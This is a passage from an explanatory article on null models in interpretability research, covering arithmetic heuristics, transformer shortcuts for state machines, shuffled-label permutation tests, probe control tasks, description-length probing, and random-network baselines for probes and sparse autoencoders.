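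The model's mistakes fit this account. Problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest training snapshot where the model was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier general algorithm.

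### State machines in a few layers

A network can also replace a step-by-step procedure with a shorter one that is exact. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite state machines, in which the current state and the next input determine the new state:

new state = δ(old state, input)

A lamp with a push button is a simple example, because each press switches it on or off. You can find its final state by following the presses one at a time. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of inputs, so it can't use one layer for each press.

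Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that every finite state machine has one. In their proof, each input is a function from the current state to the next, and two functions in a row combine into one. Pressing the button twice, for instance, is the same as doing nothing. One layer can therefore combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, the next can combine the pairs, and so on. With 100 inputs, this takes 7 layers instead of 100 steps.

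For many machines, the number of layers doesn't have to grow at all. One layer can find the state of the lamp by counting the presses and checking whether the total is even. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that a large class of machines can be built from counters like this one and memory cells that an input can reset. A transformer can simulate each of these parts with one layer and feed the results into the next layer. For the remaining machines, no fixed number of layers is enough for every input length at a reasonable size, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

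These constructions are always right, so they are not surface heuristics. A transformer trained on examples may learn something less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences. The networks saw at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so a lookup table could not have achieved this accuracy.

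The same networks did worse when the mix of inputs changed. On the lamp problem, about half the inputs in the training sequences were presses, and accuracy fell on sequences with an unusual number of presses. (In 100 fair coin tosses, more than 65 heads come up about once in a thousand tries.) This suggests that the network had learned to count presses and memorised which totals were even. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every input, remained perfect in both tests, as did a transformer trained to write out the intermediate states. Sequences with rare totals can therefore be used to test for the counting shortcut.

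### Questions that need two facts

A model can answer a factual question correctly through a simple association instead of a chain of reasoning. Suppose it is asked to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could combine the facts that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer correctly because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear in the same texts.

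Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, designed a filter against this. They searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer, under any of their names, appeared together in any document. This left 7,232 of about 100,000 candidate questions. In an earlier dataset, 85% of the questions failed a similar check against a single text collection.

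The scoring counted only questions for which the model knew both separate facts. It excluded a correct answer if the model gave the same answer when "the person" replaced the name, or if the model wrote out the linking fact while answering.

Scores were about a third of those on a comparison set with the same mix of question types and no precautions against shortcuts. The difference can't all be attributed to the co-occurrence filter, because the comparison also left out the check for guessing. The filter may also have removed many famous people, and facts about them could be easier for a model to combine.

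When GPT-4o could not write out its steps, it scored 7.6% overall, with 84.5% on questions where the linking fact was a country and 5.7% where it was a year. Years link 96% of the questions in the filtered set, so the overall score mostly reflects those questions. The country score is based on at most 166 questions. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so it could combine the facts but seldom did so without writing down the first one.

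Yang and colleagues had the complete training data for OLMo 7B, so they could be sure that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in it. The model still answered 13 of 110 usable questions correctly at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. Association between the first entity and the answer can't explain these correct answers.

### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

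Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied what language models learn from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They trained three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to write some reasoning and then choose a move in tic-tac-toe. The trained models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format.

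Comparing the models with a player that picks random legal moves changes where they appear to have improved most. The best model scored 83.1% on positions with at most two legal moves and 63.6% on those with five or more. Random play would score 76.0% and 39.2%. The model therefore covered 30% of the distance from random to perfect play on the apparently easy positions, and 40% on those with five or more moves. A short program that completes a line, blocks the opponent or takes the centre would be a stronger null model than random play.

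Several results suggest that the models depend on the form of the prompt. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a grid of characters instead of a description in words. When the board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time. This second result is harder to interpret because a position can have several equally good moves, so even a perfect player might choose a different one. The rate of corresponding moves was about the same for boards whose rotated versions had appeared in training and for boards that were new in every orientation, so the models were not just recalling stored positions.

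Probes gave similar results. Even before training, they could read from the activations whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less successful at reading strategic facts, such as the need to block, and training did not improve this. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had learned to make more use of information already explicit in the prompt, but they don't extend this conclusion to the largest models. The probes also read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss anything it worked out while writing.

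### Can enough heuristics amount to a rule?

If a set of heuristics gives the right answer in every case, it is hard to say what the network lacks. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions, so a finite set of rules of thumb could be enough to play it perfectly. Liu and colleagues call their shortcuts "perfectly valid" ways to represent a step-by-step computation. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, as others have argued about Othello-GPT. They regard arithmetic as different because no heuristic is likely to work for all possible results.

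Abstract structure has to apply to cases never seen in training, but it doesn't have to be a single algorithm. A set of heuristics could qualify if it generalised to new cases as well as the rule does, so the useful evidence is how far the heuristics generalise and how they work together.

To distinguish the rule from heuristics, a test has to change something the rule doesn't depend on but the heuristics might, such as the total number of presses or the length of the sequence. New cases of the usual kind are not enough, as the lamp problem showed. A network that still succeeds after such a change has probably learned something closer to the rule. Failure is less conclusive, because a network that has learned the rule may have too few layers to apply it to a long problem.

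Success on a problem that nobody had solved before is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The model couldn't have retrieved a stored answer, but it might have found the solution by combining many partial rules, each of which worked where it was needed.

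Intervening inside the network can give more direct evidence. Damaging one part of a patchwork should mainly affect the cases that part covers, as Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, whereas damaging a shared procedure should affect all cases. Another test is to change a stored state. If a network tracks whether the lamp is on, switching that internal value should reverse its answers for all later presses. A network that only counts presses has no such value, but changing its count by one should also reverse its answers, as long as it has learned to classify the new total.

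## What does shuffling the labels show?

Researchers can test for a surface heuristic only if they have thought of it. Shuffled labels don't require such a guess, because shuffling destroys every rule that connects the inputs with the answers. However, researchers use random labels in three different tests, which are easy to confuse:

| Test | What gets a random label | Where the score comes from | What a high score on random labels means |
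|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Each independent case, many times over | Cases held out of training | Luck, or a leak between training and test data |
| Capacity test | Each training example, once | The training examples themselves | The network has room to store them |
| Control task | Each word in the vocabulary, once | New sentences made of mostly familiar words | The probe can recognise words and memorise a label for each |

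### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often luck alone would produce a score as high as the real one.

1. Train and test the classifier on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases. Each label stays as common as before but no longer has anything to do with its input.
3. Train and test the classifier again on the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and calculate

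p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

Suppose a probe predicts whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and gets 60% of 200 test sentences right. The labels are then shuffled 999 times, and a new probe is trained on each shuffled set. The 999 scores average 50%, and three of them reach 60% or more, so p = (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.004. If the activations contained no information about the subject's number, the real score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, and its chance of ranking in the top four would be four in 1,000.

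The 1 in the formula stands for the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. Many researchers leave it out, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this can produce false positives. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have no shuffled score as high as the real one, even if none of the genes has any effect. Without the added 1, those genes get a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after any correction for the number of tests. The formula is exact if all the shuffles are different and there are no ties, and gives slightly high p-values if the same shuffle can come up twice.

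With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.001. A researcher who probes 100 combinations of layer and property, and divides the usual 5% threshold by 100 to allow for the number of tests, needs p-values of 0.0005 or less. That takes at least 1,999 shuffles per combination.

A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. A score of 51% on 20,000 sentences would be about as significant as 60% on 200. A small p-value also doesn't show that the classifier found the intended rule. The null hypothesis in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) is that the inputs and labels are independent, so any usable cue is enough to reject it. The hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, for example, would easily pass a permutation test. The test therefore rules out the same explanation as a chance baseline, but it properly accounts for luck.

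This is why *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses another null model alongside shuffled labels, a classifier that receives only short character sequences from the text of each scenario. Its score measures how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

### Cases that depend on one another

Shuffling is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every arrangement is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Repeated measurements usually break this condition. Suppose 20 patients and 20 healthy people each supply 50 recordings, and a random split puts some of each person's recordings in the training set and some in the test set. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the person and recalling that person's label, without learning anything about the disease.

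If researchers shuffle the 2,000 labels one by one, each person's recordings get a mixture of labels. Recognising the person no longer helps, so the shuffled scores fall to chance and the real score looks highly significant by comparison. If they instead shuffle the labels between people, so that all 50 recordings from one person get the same new label, recognising the person still helps and the shuffled scores stay high. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses the second method to measure how much of a classifier's performance comes from identifying people.

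The same problem arises with sentences from one document or positions from one chess game. According to *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), when data are grouped by site, family or period, researchers need to shuffle the labels within each group. They also have to rerun every step that uses the data, including the choice of settings, for each shuffle. If a researcher reports the best of 24 layers on the real labels but tests only that layer on the shuffled ones, the real score can come out higher simply because it is the best of 24 attempts.

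*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state, such as the nesting of brackets, where each label depends on the one before. It gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserves these dependencies. On the bracket task, probes trained on the swapped labels scored about 24%, the same score one could get from knowing only the position in the sequence. Probes trained on the real labels scored 100%.

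*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests two networks, BIOT and REVE, that process recordings of brain activity. The experimenters shuffled the diagnoses of whole participants 100 times and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For Alzheimer's disease, the probes reached 0.836 and 0.860, and no shuffle matched either score, so p was 1/101, or 0.0099.

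Distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia was harder. BIOT's score of 0.687 had a p-value of 0.0198, because one shuffle matched it. REVE's score was almost the same, at 0.670, but nine shuffles matched it, giving a p-value of 0.099, above the usual 5% threshold. The REVE analysis used a different procedure, and its shuffled scores were more spread out. A score can't be judged by its distance from 0.5 alone, because chance produces larger deviations in some set-ups than in others.

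### Training a network on random labels

A permutation test uses scores on held-out cases, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured scores on the training examples in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave each training photograph a random label that stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn the labels only by storing them. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

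| Network | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The null model here is the network trained on random labels. Inception trained on the true labels does no better than this null model on the training data, but 76 points better on the test data. Low training error is therefore no evidence that a network has learned structure. The result also holds on the larger ImageNet dataset, where a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, although the experimenters had not adjusted any training settings for them.

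Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each described by d numbers. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters, and their small Inception network has 1.65 million. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found parameters that fit shuffled labels, and took only slightly longer than with real labels.

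These results don't show that a network trained on real labels has memorised them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks had learned what remained of the real pattern and memorised the exceptions. Farné and colleagues later analysed this combination.

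*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reanalyses the experiment, whose philosophical significance is still under discussion. Classical learning theory guarantees that training and test error will be close if the set of functions a learner can choose from is limited enough. Large networks can represent far too many functions for the guarantee to apply, unless training only ever reaches a small part of that set. The random labels rule this out, because a learner limited to a small set of functions would have failed to fit them, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly.

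So the classical theory can't explain why these networks generalise. But its guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, so a flexible learner that lacks the guarantee may still do well on the data it actually encounters.

Many theorists now propose that, among the functions that fit the training data, networks tend to find simple ones. Wilson argued in 2025 that a flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity is enough to reproduce the results of Zhang and colleagues. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function with success on new data. Simplicity also depends on how one describes the function. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but choosing α well can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the data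 suit the kind of simplicity the network is biased towards. That may well be true of photographs and language, but the random-label experiment gives no evidence either way.

A network trained on random labels still learns something. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, then continued with 25,000 different photographs. In some set-ups it learned the new labels faster than a network starting from scratch, whether those labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge a network's parameters, which can speed up later learning by itself, but the advantage remained when the researchers scaled the parameters back to their original size.

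They traced part of the speed-up to the first layer. Small patches of a photograph vary more in some ways, such as overall brightness, than in others, and the first layer's parameters had aligned with these main directions of variation. The network had learned something about photographs, though nothing about their labels. In other set-ups, the earlier training slowed the network down because its later layers had become too specialised. A network trained on shuffled labels is therefore a sound null model for claims about the link between inputs and labels, but a poor one for claims about what a network has learned about its inputs.

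### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small trained network, so it can memorise too. If it predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations with 97% accuracy, it may have found categories that the model learned. Or it may have used the activations only to identify each word, and memorised from its own training data that "dog" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word.

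They start from a real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with each label about as common as in the real task, and use it for every occurrence of that word. If "run" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run". The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and recall its label. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training, plus a few lucky guesses on the rest.

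selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They tested whether a probe could identify each word's part of speech and its head, the word it depends on grammatically. For the control version of the head task, they randomly assigned each word type a rule that made its head either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

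| Probe | Parts of speech | Control | Selectivity | Heads | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for heads) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |

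On parts of speech, the linear probe and the larger ones are almost equally accurate, but the larger ones can also learn over 92% of the arbitrary labels, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain a probe, hardly helped.

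The control task shows that the probe could have memorised the words, but not whether it did so in the real task. A selectivity of 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the probe's accuracy come from ELMo. A partial-input baseline has the same limit, since it shows only that a network could have ignored the premise.

The check still catches mistakes in newer work. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes with a hidden layer seemed to recover an object's colour from the activations of six language models. The right colour was among a probe's ten highest-ranked answers at least 82% of the time. Control probes did as well or better on all six models, so these results were not evidence that the activations encoded colour. A likely reason is that a few colours cover most objects, so ten answers will often include the right one. On a task that required naming an object's category,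 selectivity reached 74 to 77 points.

### One label per word or one per example

A control task works only if the random labels follow a pattern that the probe can learn from the training data and apply to the test data. In Hewitt and Liang's design, every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. If each example got its own random label instead, there would be no pattern to learn, and even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance on new examples.

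Some recent papers blur this distinction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task only as one with random labels for the inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for its control task but gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer, and treats above-chance accuracy on these answers as a sign of the probe's capacity. A probe tested on held-out questions would score about 25% whatever its capacity, so "selectivity" would just be accuracy minus chance.

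In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for 13 language models score between 69% and 91% on a three-way task with real labels, and average 33.2% with shuffled labels. The difference shows that the activations are related to the labels and that the procedure has no obvious leak, but it doesn't show how much the probes could memorise.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticised the design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Real words are often ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), whereas each word in a control task has exactly one label. They pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label the word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new.

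This is not much of a problem for a test of memorisation, but it matters more when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe, as Hewitt and Liang recommended, because they will favour probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues questioned penalising memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising its words. The obvious reply is that their objection concerns what the language model has memorised, while a control task measures how well the probe can memorise.

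Their deeper objection comes from information theory. A probe's predictions give a lower limit on the information that the activations contain about the labels:

information in the activations ≥ uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains given the probe's predictions

A more accurate probe brings the limit closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations.

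Pimentel and colleagues accepted an awkward consequence of the same reasoning. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then reveal something about English but nothing about the network. The ease with which a probe can extract the information is what distinguishes a trained network, and they called for a precise definition of that ease. In doing so, they conceded much of the case for limiting the probe, even if selectivity is a rough way to do it.

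They proposed keeping the real labels and simplifying the activations instead, for example by replacing each with a fixed vector for the word. The loss of information shows how much the context contributed. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found this criterion and selectivity almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, which have no equivalent of word types. The designer has to decide what else a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising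 the position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

### Control accuracy depends on the activations too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself could learn a control task. But the probe has to identify each word from its activations, which is easier with some activations than others. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) demonstrated this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters.

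| Probe | GPT-2: parts of speech | GPT-2: control | Random copy: parts of speech | Random copy: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| With hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |

The probe with hidden layers scored 24 points lower on the control task when only the network changed, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between layers or networks may reflect how easily a probe can recognise the words.

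This affects one of Hewitt and Liang's own results. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggested that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes words easier to identify, not because it represents parts of speech better. That is plausible, but the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better either, because selectivity would also rise if the layer kept less information about which word it was processing.

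### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations, as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. They imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits. This is 0.04 bits when q is 97% and 5.5 bits when the probe gives 45 labels equal probability.

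Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next block, and they retrain on everything Bob now has.
4. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

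The description length is the total number of bits used to send the labels. If the probe can learn a regularity from a few examples, nearly all the later labels take few bits to send. With random labels, the number of bits per label stays high for longer, because the probe cannot predict a word's label until it has been trained on that word.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: parts of speech | Accuracy: control | Thousands of bits: parts of speech | Thousands of bits: control |
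|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. A word has the same vector in every sentence, which is enough to determine its random label but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. Describing the random labels still took nearly twice as many bits. On this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten versions of the probe, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

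An alternative code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe itself, gave similar results. This code also removes unneeded neurons from the probe. On the network's first layer, the probe for real labels kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels.

Measuring description length removes the need to search for a selective probe, but the result still has to be compared with a control. A length of 96,000 bits is hard to interpret without knowing that random labels take 515,000. The length also depends on the code, as the simplicity of a function does, so two lengths are comparable only if they come from the same kind of probe and the same sequence of blocks.

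### Splitting the data by word

A simpler precaution is to test a probe only on words that were not in its training set. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), where they trained linear probes to read from a language model's activations how often a given letter occurs in a word. They argued that this made control tasks unnecessary, because memorising the count for each training word would not help a probe with new words.

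*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) supports the argument. In its tasks on word sequences, the training and test sets had no sequences in common, and the control probes did worse than always guessing the average. Their scores were therefore negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For example, if the real probe scores 0.5 and the control scores −0.1, selectivity is 0.6. In such a case, a control task adds nothing and can even make the probe look better than it is.

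The same paper shows that low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean failure when words do recur. Selectivity for the distance between a word and its head was negative throughout training, because a probe could identify the word more easily than the distance. Yet selectivity rose steadily as the language model learned.

When the data are split by word, a table that looks up exact matches fails, but a nearest-neighbour table can still succeed. Language models divide long words into several tokens, and in one of their tests Datta and colleagues took the activation at the word's last token, which different words can share. If "jumping" is in the training set and "walking" is in the test set, a probe can use the ending "ing" to predict that "walking" contains at least one "g". Their separate test on single tokens avoids this problem because no token is in both sets. Splitting by word has another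 drawback for parts of speech, because words such as "the" and "of" make up much of any text, and each can be in the training set or the test set but not both.

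## What can be read from an untrained network or a table of word vectors?

Control tasks measure how much a probe could have memorised. A probe that memorises nothing can still mislead, because the input may already contain the property that the probe reads. If reviews with the word "awful" are nearly always unfavourable, a network only has to pass that word on for a probe to read the verdict from its activations. To claim that the network computed something, researchers need to compare it with a system that received the same input but lacks the computation. They mostly use the same network with random parameters or a table of word vectors.

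### The "learned" condition

Li and colleagues make this comparison when they ask whether a world model is learned. In their notation, f₁ turns an input x into activations, and a simple function g, usually a linear one, reads the state of the world from the activations. The condition fails if some function h of the same simple kind gives

h(x) = g(f₁(x))

In that case the state was already there to be read from the input, and the network did no more than preserve it.

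Tables of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. A series of measurements can also contain information about quantities that were not measured. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, for example, and two successive angles are enough to estimate the speed. A theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 generalises this. If a system's state has n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive observations of a single quantity normally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A network that predicts such a series could therefore seem to have discovered the hidden state when it had only kept the last few observations.

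The comparison between h and g can be unfair if the activations have many more dimensions than the input, since a linear function of more numbers has more freedom to fit. Li and colleagues suggest then passing the input through a random function whose output has as many dimensions as the activations. If a simple function can't read the state from that output either, the network's computation is probably what made the state readable from the activations.

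### A network with random parameters

The usual random function is the network with random parameters. It still gives each word its own vector, and in hundreds of dimensions the random vectors of different words are nearly perpendicular. Averaging the vectors over a review therefore preserves a good deal of information about which words the review contains. A probe can learn from its own training data which directions go with unfavourable reviews, as the probe on the randomised BERT did.

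*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns that demonstration into a statistical test. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of a network, each with new random parameters, and counted how many copies scored at least as high as the trained network. The p-value uses the same formula as the shuffled-label test, so 20 copies can be enough to get below 0.05.

In classifying the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. BERT may still represent sentiment better than the copies do, and its advantage over them grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but most of it comes from the identity of each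 word, which random layers preserve. The paper recommends reporting the trained network's gain over the random copies.

In a third experiment, a probe predicted the coordinates of places around the world from the internal representations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its accuracy was measured by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. This time the experimenters kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The gap between trained and random layers at the end of the network was about 25 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it, but most of what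 the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

How much to randomise depends on the claim. The paper lists several options and recommends that researchers state which they used, because each addresses a different question. The first column of this table comes from that list, and the other two explain what each option implies.

| Randomised part | What survives | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
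| All parameters | The architecture and the input | Did training contribute to the score? |
| All layers except the word vectors | The trained word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block of layers | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the result depend on this block? |
| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
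| Nothing, but training stops early | What the network had learned by then | Did the property appear late in training? |
| The labels | The whole network | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

Choosing the wrong null model can make a test useless. A random rotation is a good null model for the claim that a particular neuron stands for a concept, but it doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's coefficients to match gives exactly the same predictions.

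### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept, such as legal terminology.

To check this at scale, they have a language model read the passages in which a feature is active and briefly describe the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions are supposed to show that the feature is meaningful.

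Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores came close to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred. The procedure evidently depends on a word having similar vectors each time it occurs, which is true even in a random network.

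A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and the description predicts the feature's activity very well. Heap and colleagues found that most features in the randomised networks responded this way, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. They could therefore tell the networks apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across words. The standard scores do not measure this spread.

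The overlap isn't universal. The randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess found clear differences between trained and random versions. The size of the random parameters also matters. Pythia's starting parameters resembled the trained network less than did random parameters with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, so a newly initialised network may be too weak a null model.

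These experiments randomise the network and train the autoencoder as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network (mainly Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model) and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version the list of directions was random and fixed. In another, the rule that decides which features are active was largely random and fixed. A third started with random directions and let training adjust them, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

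The partly random autoencoders scored close to the fully trained ones on the main tests. They scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. When a single feature had to identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50. Another test involved changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on this test, and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

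The third version, which produced the closest matches, is a questionable null model. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in new, learned components, so this version may contain the structure that a null model should lack. Training the directions clearly matters for two of the measures. With directions that really were fixed, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% when fully trained, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. On the single-feature test, however, fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by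 chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, for which the true directions were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

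### How to make a table of word vectors

A random network has learned nothing, so it is too weak a null model for some claims about language models. Static word embeddings are a stronger null model because they are learned from text, though they do no computation on the input sentence.

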